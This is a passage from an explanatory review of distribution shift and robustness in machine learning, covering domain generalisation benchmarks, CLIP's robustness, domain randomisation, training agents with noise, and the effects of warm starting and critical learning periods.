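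Colored MNIST is an artificial problem with a known shortcut, and the advantage of specialised methods largely disappears on more realistic data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared 14 methods, including group DRO and IRM, in the final version of their testbed, DomainBed. They trained 58,000 networks, tried 20 random settings for each method and unseen source, and ran the study three times. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, and none of the improvements was statistically significant.

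They also compared ordinary training with the best published result on each of four data sets. Ordinary training averaged 81.9% accuracy and the published results averaged 81.6%. Ordinary training did better on three of the data sets, but on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it reached 85.5% against the published 87.8%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz caution that their networks were larger than those in some of the earlier papers, which may explain part of the strong result for ordinary training. They also note that most of the specialised methods become ordinary training when their extra penalty is set to zero, so a tuned method can match ordinary training even if its penalty doesn't help.

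Tuning is also difficult when the target is unseen, because the network that is most accurate on held-out images from the training sources may not be the best on the target. In the hardest Colored MNIST test, a network that follows colour would score 85% on these held-out images and one that follows shape 75%, so a developer who chose by this accuracy would pick the wrong network. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using images from the unseen source, ordinary training gained 2.3 points. They do not regard this as a valid test, but the gain shows that better ways of choosing a model could help more than any of the 13 alternatives to ordinary training did.

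Later papers disagree about what DomainBed implies. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that ordinary training still has failures despite DomainBed's results, and that researchers may not have found a much better method yet. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) points out that most specialised methods do beat ordinary training on artificial tasks such as Colored MNIST. This is weak support for those methods, because most of them had only a small advantage in the comparison above. Ordinary training has also improved since DomainBed. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) added several refinements to it and found that each one raised accuracy, in some cases by over 2%. A new method that only beats the ordinary training of 2020 may therefore offer no advantage today.

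### One training distribution or several

The design of a network can also reduce its dependence on the training distribution. *MixRoute* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on networks that plan delivery routes. Most such networks train on customers scattered evenly over a square, and they do worse when real customers form clusters or stripes. The usual remedy is to train on several kinds of layout. MixRoute trains only on evenly scattered customers but changes how the network normalises its internal signals, or rescales them to a standard average and spread. It normalises each signal in three ways, using statistics from the whole batch, from one routing problem and from one customer, and learns how to weight the results.

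The table shows how much longer the routes were, on average, than those of a conventional route-planning program. In the first task, one vehicle visits 100 places. In the second, vehicles of limited capacity serve 100 customers.

| Network | Training layouts | One vehicle | Limited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMO, on which the other two build | One | 1.70% | 2.83% |
| AMDKD-POMO | Several | 1.05% | 1.41% |
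| MixRoute | One | 0.87% | 0.72% |

MixRoute shows that training on one distribution can give better results than many researchers had assumed. It does not show that one distribution is better than several, because Yi and colleagues compared it with networks that other teams had already trained in different ways. A direct test would train MixRoute on one distribution and on several, with the same number of training steps. The closest comparison in the table is between the first two rows, where the network trained on several distributions did better. This comparison is also imperfect, because that network, AMDKD-POMO, learned from several teacher networks as well.

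MixRoute also did worse on some shifts. With clustered customers, its routes in the first task were 2.12% longer than those of the conventional program, compared with 1.12% for AMDKD-POMO. When vehicle capacities or demand relative to capacity changed, its routes were 3.36% longer, compared with 1.68% for another network trained on varied capacities. Better normalisation and more varied training data may therefore work best together.

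### Web-scale variety and CLIP

The strongest case for varied data came from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned web images and can classify a picture by comparing it with a short description of each class. It had much higher effective robustness than ordinary models on sketches, unusual photographs and other difficult versions of ImageNet.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so the cause of its robustness was unclear. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible causes: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of captions in training, the use of descriptions in testing, and the loss function. In one test, to separate the effect of captions from that of the choice of images, they recovered the original web text for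 part of ImageNet and trained models on these images with their captions. The captions alone brought little or no robustness. They concluded that the more varied distribution of images was the main cause and that the other four factors contributed little or nothing.

Adding sources does not always make a model more robust. In *Quality Not Quantity*, also from 2022, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues trained CLIP models on six public collections of captioned images. No single collection was best for every shift, and models trained on combined collections were often less robust than a model trained on the best single one. The third source in the cow example had a similar effect. Adding a collection in which a shortcut works well makes the shortcut more useful on average, so a collection in which it fails does less to discourage it. A developer who knows which shift to expect may therefore do better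 with one well-chosen source than with everything available.

As with ImageNet-C, models might score well on these tests because their training images resembled the test images. In 2023, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues examined this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They removed images from LAION until the remaining ones were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training images are. CLIP models trained on the reduced collection did worse on some tests, but their overall performance remained high.

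Removing the images closest to a test set can leave many other sketches and paintings in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports a stricter check, using one collection from LAION that contained only natural photographs and another that contained only renditions, such as drawings and paintings. Models trained on one style did much worse on the other, and examples of the tested style accounted for a significant part of CLIP's performance. This is compatible with the earlier finding that near-copies of the test images explain little of CLIP's robustness, because other images in the same style can explain much of it. Large web collections thus help partly because they include styles that an ImageNet model would not have seen.

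### What success under every shift would imply

No method so far works on every unseen source. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives a mathematical answer to what a model would have to learn to do so. A causal model describes which variables influence which others and how strongly, so it can predict what happens when something changes one of them. Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent's decisions stay close to the best possible under a large set of such changes, one can work out an approximate causal model of its environment from these decisions alone. The model becomes exact if the decisions are perfect.

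The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lawn is wet or dry and wins 1 if it is right. We want to know how likely the lawn is to be wet when someone has switched off the sprinkler. We tell the agent that someone will wet the lawn directly with probability m and otherwise switch off the sprinkler, and we raise m until the agent changes its bet from dry to wet. A perfect agent changes when both outcomes are equally likely. If it does so at m = 0.375, then

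0.375 + 0.625 × (chance of a wet lawn with the sprinkler off) = 0.5

and the chance is 20%. If the agent's choices may fall short of the best expected reward by up to 0.05, it can change its bet when the probability of a wet lawn is anywhere from 47.5% to 52.5%. The answer then lies between 16% and 24%. Richens and Everitt show that many tests of this kind, with different variables and mixtures, reveal the whole model of everything that affects the reward.

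The main theorem assumes a set of shifts that includes changes to each variable and random mixtures of these changes, and an agent that knows which shift has taken place. These conditions are demanding, so good scores on a few unfamiliar test sets, such as CLIP's, do not imply that a model has learned the causes behind its data. The theorem also covers only tasks in which the decision does not affect the variables that determine the reward. The agent's bet does not change how wet the lawn is, but a robot that moves objects changes its own surroundings.

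The theorem describes what a successful agent must have learned, not how to train one. It does not imply that data from many sources will produce a causal model, that IRM will find one, or that ordinary training cannot. It does explain why data from a fixed set of sources may not be enough. Different causal models can predict the same training data but make different predictions about what happens after a change that none of the sources contains.

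## Whether agents should practise in clean or in noisy environments

Robots and game-playing agents usually learn in simulators, where developers can generate new training conditions instead of collecting data from new places. Developers therefore have to decide how much noise to include. Training with noise may prepare an agent for an unpredictable world, but it can also make the task harder to learn.

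Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish disturbances by how quickly they change. Errors in sensors and motors change at every step. A robot's weight or the floor's friction stays the same throughout an episode (one attempt at the task) but may differ in the next. An agent can notice a slippery floor after a few steps and adjust its walk, but it cannot predict the next random sensor error.

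### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation varies the simulator's properties at random between episodes. Ordinary training looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward in one simulated world. Domain randomisation looks for the behaviour with the best average over many worlds:

maximise: average over worlds θ of (expected total reward in world θ)

Here θ is a list of the simulator's properties, such as friction and lighting, and the developer chooses the range for each. If the ranges are wide enough, the real world may look to the agent like one more variation.

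Tobin, Fong and colleagues made the method widely known in 2017 with *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*. They trained a network to locate objects on a table using only simulated images with random textures, lights and camera positions. The images did not look realistic, but the network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. A robot that relied on it grasped the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy fell markedly when they used fewer than about 1,000 textures.

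Locating an object does not require a correct simulation of physics, whereas handling one does. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the cube with its fingers. Engineers did not have to choose the final ranges, because a program widened them automatically:

1. Each property starts at a single value.
2. From time to time, the program sets one property to the edge of its current range and measures how well the hand performs.
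3. If performance is above a threshold, the program widens the range. If it is below a second, lower threshold, the program narrows it.

OpenAI tested each version of the hand 10 times on a real cube containing sensors. Solving a fully scrambled cube took 43 successful moves in a row. The hand averaged 1.8 moves after training with ranges set by engineers, 3.8 with automatic widening, and 26.8 with automatic widening and much more training. The last version solved the whole cube in 2 of 10 attempts. Most of the improvement came with the extra training, but the ranges also grew during that training, so these tests do not separate the two effects.

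### More levels in Procgen

Procgen is a set of 16 video games in which a program generates the levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on few levels scored well on those levels and much worse on new ones. Test scores rose as the number of training levels grew, and in some games agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores.

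In many of the games, scores on the training levels also rose once there were enough levels, even though the agent saw each one less often. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large collection contains easier levels from which an agent can learn skills for the harder ones.

These results support training on varied levels, but not necessarily adding noise. Every Procgen level follows the same rules, and an action has much the same effect in all of them. Random errors in sensors or motors make an action's effect harder to recognise, so they could slow learning even where more levels would help.

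### The cost of wide ranges

Training on a range of worlds that includes very unusual ones can make an agent too cautious in ordinary ones. Suppose a robot has to choose its grip force before touching an object. It scores 0 if it drops the object, and otherwise 100 minus the force it uses, because a strong grip wastes energy and may cause damage. The real object needs a force of 22, but the developers think it needs 20.

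| Force needed in the simulator | Best force to learn | Score on the real object |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Anywhere from 15 to 25 | 25 | 75 |
| Anywhere from 5 to 80 | 52.5 | 47.5 |

The narrow range protects the robot against the developers' error with little downside. The wide range makes the robot squeeze ordinary objects far too hard, and it still drops 37% of the simulated ones. A robot that can feel the object slip could avoid much of this by starting gently and tightening its grip. OpenAI's hand had a memory so that it could adapt in this way, and when the researchers suddenly changed the simulated physics, it performed worse for a while and then recovered.

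He, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ASAP* that domain randomisation can make humanoid robots too cautious for agile movements. They measured how a real robot's movements differed from the simulation, trained a model of the difference, and added that model to the simulator. After further training in the corrected simulator, the robot followed the intended movements more closely than with domain randomisation.

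Randomisation is still useful for training robots to walk. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues trained controllers for two humanoid robots in simulations with randomised physics, rough ground and pushes. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics card because thousands of simulations ran in parallel. When simulated practice is this fast, it matters less that noise slows learning.

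### Noise and a simulated walker

Zhao and colleagues compared clean and noisy training. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for deep networks, to teach a simulated two-legged figure to walk. Each table cell gives the average score after clean training, followed by the average score after training with that row's disturbance at strength 0.2. The averages cover 12 trained networks with 20 tests each.

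| Disturbance | None in the test | Strength 0.2 in the test | Strength 0.4 in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 3,724 / 3,683 | 2,522 / 3,036 | 938 / 1,304 |
| Noise in the actions | 3,679 / 3,597 | 2,096 / 3,044 | 920 / 1,952 |
| Physics that changes at every step | 3,756 / 3,762 | 3,134 / 3,225 | 2,529 / 2,660 |
| Physics that changes between episodes | 3,725 / 3,418 | 3,229 / 2,985 | 2,462 / 2,468 |

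Training with noisy sensors or actions improved scores when the test had the same kind of noise, and lowered them only slightly in the clean test. Training with action noise still helped a lot when the test noise was twice as strong as in training. Changing the physics at every step made little difference. Domain randomisation, in the last row, lowered the average score by about 8% in the first two tests, but these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

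Across the walker and the four other tasks, domain randomisation often made networks more robust, including to noise that changed at every step. On some tasks, however, noise made agents more likely to fail to learn, particularly noise in the sensors.

Training scores are a poor guide to which method will cope with noise. Zhao and colleagues compared seven variants of PPO on five tasks under four kinds of disturbance. In 18 of the 20 combinations of task and disturbance, variants with higher training scores tended to do worse in the disturbed tests. A developer who used training scores to choose between clean and noisy practice would usually choose clean, even where practising with noise gave better results later.

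### The Indoor-Training Effect

In some games, clean practice gives better results even when the test is noisy. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) tested agents on noisy versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. Agents trained on the clean game often scored higher than those trained on the noisy game itself.

In MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions*, Bono compares practising in a clean environment to learning tennis indoors. A player may master the strokes more easily there and then play better on a windy court than someone who learned in the wind.

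The researchers rebuilt the three games on small grids so that a computer could list every possible position. They created 60 environments: 33 for Pac-Man, 18 for Pong and 9 for Breakout. Of these, 36 have noise added to the rules, and most of the others differ in the grid or in how the ghosts or the opponent's paddle move.

The noise changes the probability of moving from one position to another. If a game has N positions and a certain move leads to position j with probability p, the new probability is

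(N × p + δ) / (N + the sum of δ over all positions)

Before each game, the program draws a random number δ for each transition from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 (low noise) or 0.5 (high noise). The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

In a game with 1,000 positions, a jump that the normal rules forbid has p = 0, so with δ = 0.1 its new probability is about 0.0001. Each such jump is very unlikely, but there are almost 1,000 of them. About half of the δ values are negative and would give forbidden jumps negative probabilities, which a working program has to correct. If it sets these probabilities to zero, about 4% of moves under low noise and about 17% under high noise lead to a random position, so the ghosts in Pac-Man seem to teleport.

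For the main results, Bono and colleagues trained 500 agents in each condition for 1,000 episodes and tested them every 10 episodes. They used two learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, and two ways of choosing when to try a new action. Clean-trained agents did better in most of the comparisons shown for all three games, under both low and high noise. One of the exceptions was on a small Pac-Man grid.

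With 500 agents per condition, even a tiny difference in average score can be statistically significant. The significance tests therefore show that many of the differences were not due to chance, but not that they were large.

The effect also appeared when the researchers changed the behaviour of the ghosts or the paddle instead of adding random jumps. Agents trained against ghosts that moved at random did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts. The advantage was smaller in Pong, and the direction of that result is unclear because the text and the figure captions are inconsistent about which paddle the agents trained against.

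### Why the clean game may teach the right moves

The kind of noise in these games may explain why clean-trained agents lose so little by never having seen it. On average, the random jumps lead to every position equally often, whatever the agent does. If a jump happens with probability q, the value of an action in the noisy game is approximately

(1 − q) × (its value under the normal rules) + q × (the average value of all positions)

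The second term is the same for every action, so it cannot affect which action is best. The first term gives later rewards less weight, because the agent's plans are more likely to be interrupted before they produce those rewards.

Reinforcement learning already gives less weight to later rewards, by multiplying a reward's value by a discount factor γ (0.9 in these experiments) for each step of delay. If we ignore the end of the game, the best strategy for the noisy game is the best strategy for the clean game with γ × (1 − q) in place of γ. This discount factor is about 0.86 under low noise and 0.75 under high noise.

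The ideal agent for the noisy game therefore plans less far ahead than the ideal agent for the clean game, but otherwise needs the same skills. The end of the game complicates this, since no further jumps can happen once Pac-Man has been caught. Bono and colleagues do not make this argument, which is an inference from the formula for the noise. It would not apply to a disturbance that calls for a different response, such as a wind that always blows from the left.

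### Learning speed and unfinished learning

Practice on the noisy game should eventually teach an agent to play that game at least as well as clean practice would, even if clean practice teaches nearly the right strategy. Q-learning in these experiments keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each position. In a fixed environment, the table converges to the values of the best strategy for that environment if the agent keeps trying every action in every position and the learning rate falls gradually on a suitable schedule.

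The program redraws the noise before each game, but both agents face the same average conditions in the test. The result therefore suggests that the noise-trained agents had not found the best strategy for those conditions. Agents may learn a good strategy faster from clean practice when practice time is limited.

Bono and colleagues report that the gap remained at 1,000 episodes, where they regard the agents as having converged. Scores can level off before an agent has found the best strategy, and the learning rule makes this likely. After each move, Q-learning updates the table as follows:

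new value = old value + 0.05 × (reward + 0.9 × best value in the next position − old value)

Each visit moves the estimate only 5% of the way towards the latest result. If the result were always the same, removing 90% of an initial error would take 45 visits. Many positions in a small game may receive fewer visits than that. For example, a grid with 10 free squares, one ghost and 5 food pellets has up to 10 × 10 × 2⁵ = 3,200 positions, since each pellet is either present or eaten. If an episode lasts 20 moves, 1,000 episodes provide 20,000 updates, or about 6 per position, and the agent divides these between several actions.

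The fixed learning rate also prevents the estimates from settling when results are random. With a rate of 0.05, an estimate keeps fluctuating about 16% as much as the individual results do. Suppose one move leads to a position worth 50 and another to a position worth 45, but each has a one-in-six chance of ending in a jump to a position worth −100 instead. The first move is better by 4.2 points on average, but the two estimates fluctuate by about 9 points each, so the agent will rank the moves wrongly more than a third of the time. Without the jumps, it would learn the correct order.

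A noise-trained agent could therefore remain worse than a clean-trained one even with unlimited practice, as long as its learning rate stays at 0.05. This would still be a failure of the learning procedure rather than a benefit that only clean practice can provide. To test the explanation, one could train both agents for much longer, lower the learning rate gradually, and see whether the gap closes. (For SARSA, one would also have to reduce random exploration, because SARSA estimates the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including its experiments.)

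These tables also differ from the deep networks in most current agents. A table holds a separate estimate for each position, so practice in one position does not directly improve the estimate for a similar one. A deep network can generalise between similar positions, which might reduce the harm from noise or spread the resulting errors to more positions.

In a supplement, Bono and colleagues report similar results for DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep network. They trained 50 agents per condition for 10,000 episodes, but only on Pac-Man. The main text lists deep reinforcement learning among the questions for later work. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite with deep networks when the noise affected sensors or actions, though their task, algorithm and type of noise all differed.

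### A correlation with the wrong sign

Bono and colleagues suggest that whether the clean-trained or the noise-trained agent does better depends on how they explore. If both agents try mostly the same actions in the same positions, the clean-trained one tends to do better, perhaps because it learns the same things without interference. If noise takes an agent to positions that never occur in the clean game, the clean-trained agent tends to do worse because it has not learned what to do there.

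They measure the difference in exploration as the percentage of position-action pairs that only one of the two agents tried. They define the reward gap as the clean-trained agent's reward minus the noise-trained agent's reward. According to their explanation, the reward gap should shrink or become negative as the difference in exploration grows, which would give a negative correlation. But the paper reports positive correlations of 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong.

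The sign of the correlation contradicts the paper's text and a second comparison in the paper, in which exploration differed more in the games that the noise-trained agents won. The researchers may have subtracted the rewards in the other order when they calculated the correlation, but the published version has the same definitions and figures as the earlier one.

Even if the correlation had the expected sign, it would be moderate and would not show that exploration causes the difference in reward. To show that, the researchers would have to control exploration directly, for instance by starting clean-trained agents in positions they would not normally reach.

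### Language-model agents with unreliable tools

Language-model agents face other kinds of noise. For example, when an agent handles a customer's order, the customer may give contradictory instructions, or a software tool may return an error or incomplete data.

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such disturbances reduce performance. It added noise to tests of customer service, delivery and other everyday tasks, and to question-answering tests that require searching for information. A language model generated the noise from instructions that the researchers had tuned to make OpenAI's o3 model fail as often as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. The noise may therefore be harsher than a random sample of everyday problems.

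Accuracy was 20.8% lower on average in the tests with noise than in those without. For example, GPT-5.2 scored 81% on the customer-service tests without noise, 72% with noisy users and 61% with noisy tools. The tests used models available by early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

Wang and colleagues suggest that models can often infer what a confused user means, but cannot infer the contents of a database when the tool that reads it has failed. Failed tool calls were the most harmful kind of tool noise, and contradictory instructions were the most harmful kind of user noise. Most of the models they tested for the effect of timing also performed worse when noise came in the middle of a task than when it came at the beginning or end.

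Models that wrote out more reasoning were not generally more robust. They sometimes treated a misleading tool result as important and built an argument around it. Wang and colleagues think one cause may be that developers remove such noise from the data they use to train reasoning.

### Mixing clean and noisy attempts

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained agents to cope with noise using a method called NoisyAgent. It makes some users vague, inconsistent or long-winded, and makes some tools fail or return incomplete, misleading or unnecessary information. Another language model creates these disturbances without changing the user's underlying goal, because rewards would be misleading if the task became impossible.

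NoisyAgent builds on the GRPO family of group-based training methods, in which the model attempts each task many times. At most half of the attempts are noisy, and the method compares each attempt only with others of the same kind, clean or noisy.

Suppose 6 of 8 clean attempts succeed but only 2 of 8 noisy ones do. If the method compared all 16 together, every success would have an advantage of 1 and every failure −1. The noisy attempts' advantages would average −0.5, so training would discourage much of what the model did under noise, including sensible steps that failed because of a broken tool. If the method compared the noisy attempts only with each other, their advantages would average zero, and each noisy success would have an advantage of 1.73 instead of 1.

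The amount of noise also depends on the model's progress. Training starts without noise. When the success rate on noisy attempts is within 5 percentage points of the rate on clean ones, the program makes the noise stronger and adds more noisy attempts. Similarly, OpenAI's program for the robot hand widened a range only after the hand had learned to cope with the edge of that range.

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones matter. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested it on delivery tasks with and without noise. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed.

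| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| Clean attempts only | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Clean and noisy attempts, no gradual increase | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| Clean and noisy attempts, noise gradually increased | 21.50 | 22.25 |

Training with noise in every attempt made the model perform worse than clean training did, even on the noisy test. Training on a mixture of clean and noisy attempts produced better results on that test than clean training. Most of the improvement came from the mixture, and increasing the noise gradually added only 1.5 points on the noisy test and 0.75 on the clean one.

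The scores are consistent with a test of 100 tasks with four attempts each. With so few attempts, differences below about 5 points could easily be due to chance, including the 2.75-point gap between clean training and constant noise on the noisy test and the effect of gradually increasing the noise. The 6.5-point gap between clean training and constant noise on the clean test is more convincing. The repetitions appear to be repeated tests of the same trained model, so they do not show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

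Chen and colleagues made this detailed comparison only on delivery tasks. They compared the complete method, NoisyAgent, with clean training in six areas, including retail, air travel and telecommunications, using models with 8 billion and 32 billion weights. NoisyAgent did better in all 12 cases, on both noisy and clean tests. The smaller model gained an average of 3.8 points on noisy tests and 1.3 on clean ones, and the larger model gained 4.7 and 1.8.

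Training also changed how the agent behaved under noise. On retail tasks, the 8-billion-weight model made 11.4 tool calls per task, down from 13.9 before training, and wrote about twice as much text. In one task, a customer wanted to return a keyboard and a mouse while some tools were failing. The untrained model found both orders but then started recommending desk lamps and never processed the return. The trained model returned both items. In 78% of the 23 retail tasks that only the trained model completed under noise, the untrained model had gathered the necessary information but not taken the final step.

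All this noise is synthetic, and the noisy test contains many of the same types of disturbance as the training. According to the appendix, the training tasks also came from the same two benchmark families as the test tasks. Clean training had that advantage too, so the comparison between the methods is still useful, but it does not show how well the agent would cope with real customers or unfamiliar kinds of failure.

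### A possible reconciliation

The delivery scores suggest how noise can harm learning in one experiment and help it in another. On the noisy test, clean training scored 16.00 and training with noise in every attempt scored 13.25, so Chen and colleagues would have found an indoor-training effect if they had compared only these two. Comparing clean training with only the full method would have supported noisy practice instead. The difference may depend on whether the agent still gets enough clean practice to learn the basic task.

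The clean test supports this reading. Training with noise in every attempt raised the model's score by only 1 point, compared with 7.5 points for training on clean attempts. The model had therefore learned little about deliveries, and the problem was not just a poor response to noise.

Group-based training makes such a failure more likely because the model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts fail. If the model attempts each task 32 times with a 10% chance of success per attempt, all 32 attempts fail on about 3% of tasks. If noise reduces that chance to 2%, all 32 fail on about 52% of tasks. The model can therefore learn from more tasks if it trains without noise, or with only weak noise at the beginning.

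Bono and colleagues compared agents trained entirely on the clean game with agents trained with full noise from the first episode. Their main comparisons did not include mixing clean and noisy training or gradually increasing the noise, which worked best on deliveries. OpenAI's robot hand, by contrast, started training in a single simulated world, and the variation increased only as its performance improved.

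This reconciliation is inferred from separate experiments and may not be the whole explanation. Adding noise to every delivery attempt also removed the clean attempts that the program needs to decide when to increase the noise, so that version differed from the full method in two ways. Language models also start with extensive knowledge from pretraining, whereas the game agents learned everything from their own moves.

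The disturbances also differ in how much an agent can do about them. An agent can respond to a failed tool call by trying again or finding the information elsewhere, and a walker can learn a steadier gait for unreliable motors. An agent can learn little from the random jumps in the games except to plan less far ahead. A useful experiment would train agents on the clean games first and then gradually add noise, testing both random jumps and disturbances that a skilled player could counteract. If the reconciliation is right, gradual noise should at least match clean practice for both kinds of disturbance, but clearly beat it only for the kind that a player could counteract.

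## Data that changes while training goes on

Some developers change the training data on purpose, as in NoisyAgent, where training begins with clean tasks and noise increases later. The data also change when new examples keep arriving, or when an agent gets better and reaches new situations. Changing the data over time differs from mixing several kinds in every batch, where each update to the weights reflects all of them. For example, if the first half of training uses only blurred photographs, the network has to learn about sharp ones starting from weights that already suit blurred ones.

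The starting weights matter because a large network can fit the same data in many ways. A linear model with two weights shows how early data can affect the final weights. Suppose gradient descent starts at (0, 0) and trains on one example with inputs (1, 1) and label 1. It raises both weights equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5). The data then change to a single example with inputs (1, 0) and label 1. The second input is now zero, so training changes only the first weight and stops at (1, 0.5). Training on the second example alone would have given (1, 0). Both models fit the final data perfectly, but for new inputs (1, −1), the model trained on both examples predicts 0.5 and the other predicts 1.

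In this small model, the trace disappears if the first example stays in the data set, because only the weights (1, 0) fit both examples. In deep networks, keeping the old examples often does not remove the trace.

### Warm starting

A company that receives new labelled photographs every day could save computation by continuing to train yesterday's network instead of starting again from random weights. Engineers call this warm starting. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks to fit a random half of a data set, then trained them on the whole set. The table compares their accuracy on held-out images with that of networks trained on the whole set from the start. All the networks were trained with Adam, a version of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight.

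| Network and data | Random starting weights | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Three-layer network, house numbers | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

Warm starting did not reduce training accuracy, so a developer who checked only the training data would have missed the worse generalisation. Distribution shift cannot explain it, because both halves of the data came from the same distribution. Logistic regression was barely affected, probably because its loss is convex and training reaches much the same solution from any starting point.

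A few passes through the first half of the data were enough to harm generalisation. When Ash and Adams added CIFAR-10 images 1,000 at a time, the gap between networks already trained on earlier images and networks with random starting weights grew as more images arrived. Adversarial training and penalties on large weights did not close it. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size did, but networks trained with those settings took about as long to train as networks with random starting weights. Their final weights also had little in common with their starting weights, so they had apparently lost most of what they learned in the first stage.

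The networks trained without random crops and flips and at a constant learning rate, which explains the low accuracies. The gap might be smaller with a better training setup.

### Shrink and perturb

Ash and Adams propose a simple remedy, which they apply whenever new examples arrive:

1. Multiply every weight by the same number λ between 0 and 1, such as 0.6.
2. Add a small amount of random noise to the weights. In practice, the noise is a new set of random starting weights multiplied by a small number γ, such as 0.01.
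3. Train on the old and new examples together.

The first two steps amount to

new starting weights = λ × old weights + γ × random starting weights

The method may work by balancing the influence of old and new examples. With the usual classification loss, an example's influence on an update is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. A new example that the network gets wrong therefore has much more influence than a memorised one, which has almost none.

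Shrinking the weights reduces this difference without changing which class the network predicts. In a three-layer ReLU network with no bias terms, multiplying all weights by 0.6 multiplies the outputs by 0.6³ = 0.216. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct class's output is 5 higher than the other's on an old example and 2 lower on a new one.

| | Before shrinking | After shrinking |
|---|---|---|
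| Lead of the correct class, old example | 5 | 1.08 |
| Influence of the old example (1 − p) | 0.007 | 0.25 |
| Lead of the correct class, new example | −2 | −0.43 |
| Influence of the new example (1 − p) | 0.88 | 0.61 |

The new example has about 130 times as much influence as the old one before shrinking, but only 2.4 times as much afterwards. The network still gives the same answer to both.

With λ = 0.6, the networks matched the accuracy of training from random weights but trained much faster. Smaller values of λ sometimes gave higher accuracy. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) tuned both settings for a fixed data set and arrived at λ = 0.4 and γ = 0.1. Shrinking only the last layer also makes a network less confident but did not close the gap, so balance between examples is probably not the whole explanation.

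Despite these results, pretraining can still help. When Ash and Adams trained a network on one data set and then on another, the first stage often helped if the second data set was small, but random starting weights frequently gave better results when it was larger. Shrink and perturb did at least as well as the better of the two options, so a developer who uses it does not have to predict how much data makes random weights the better choice.

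### Critical learning periods

If a child has a cataract in infancy, surgery years later may not restore normal sight, because vision develops during an early critical period. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for a similar effect in image classifiers. They blurred CIFAR-10 images by reducing them to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging them again. Each network trained on the blurred images for a period, then for 160 passes on sharp ones, the same number as a network trained only on sharp images.

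If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final network made many more errors, up to three times as many. Blurring the images for 40 passes did the most harm when it began around pass 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and little or no harm when it began much later.

Other changes to the early data did less harm. Networks recovered almost completely from early training on upside-down images or with the class labels swapped. Upside-down photographs still contain edges and textures, so the first layers can learn useful features from them. Replacing the images with random noise did lasting damage, but less than blurring them did. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but learns from blurred images that photographs contain no fine detail.

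They also measured how strongly a network's output depended on the weights in each layer. In a network trained on sharp images, the middle layers mattered most. Training on blurred images made the top layer matter most instead, and this was reversed only if the blur ended early enough. These measurements show which layers failed to adapt, but they don't explain the cause.

The effect also occurred with a constant learning rate, with Adam and in a simple network trained on handwritten digits, and it was stronger in deeper networks. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found critical periods in networks without the usual non-linear units, so the effect does not require them.

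The networks in these experiments saw only blurred images early in training, so they had no fine detail to learn from at that stage. The results therefore don't show that adding blurred images to a varied training set is harmful.

### Features left over from earlier data

In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) tested several kinds of temporary change to the CIFAR-10 training data. The data changed gradually during the first 1,000 passes, and all networks then trained for another 1,500 passes on the same complete and correct data set.

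| Data during the first 1,000 passes | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, redrawn at each pass and gradually corrected | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels, fixed until gradually corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small part of the data set, gradually enlarged | 0.18% | 23.4% |

Wrong labels did less harm when they changed at every pass, just as fresh noise generally does less harm than fixed noise. Starting with a small set did the most harm, although all its labels were correct. A network can memorise a small set using features that work poorly on other images, and may then keep those features when more images are added.

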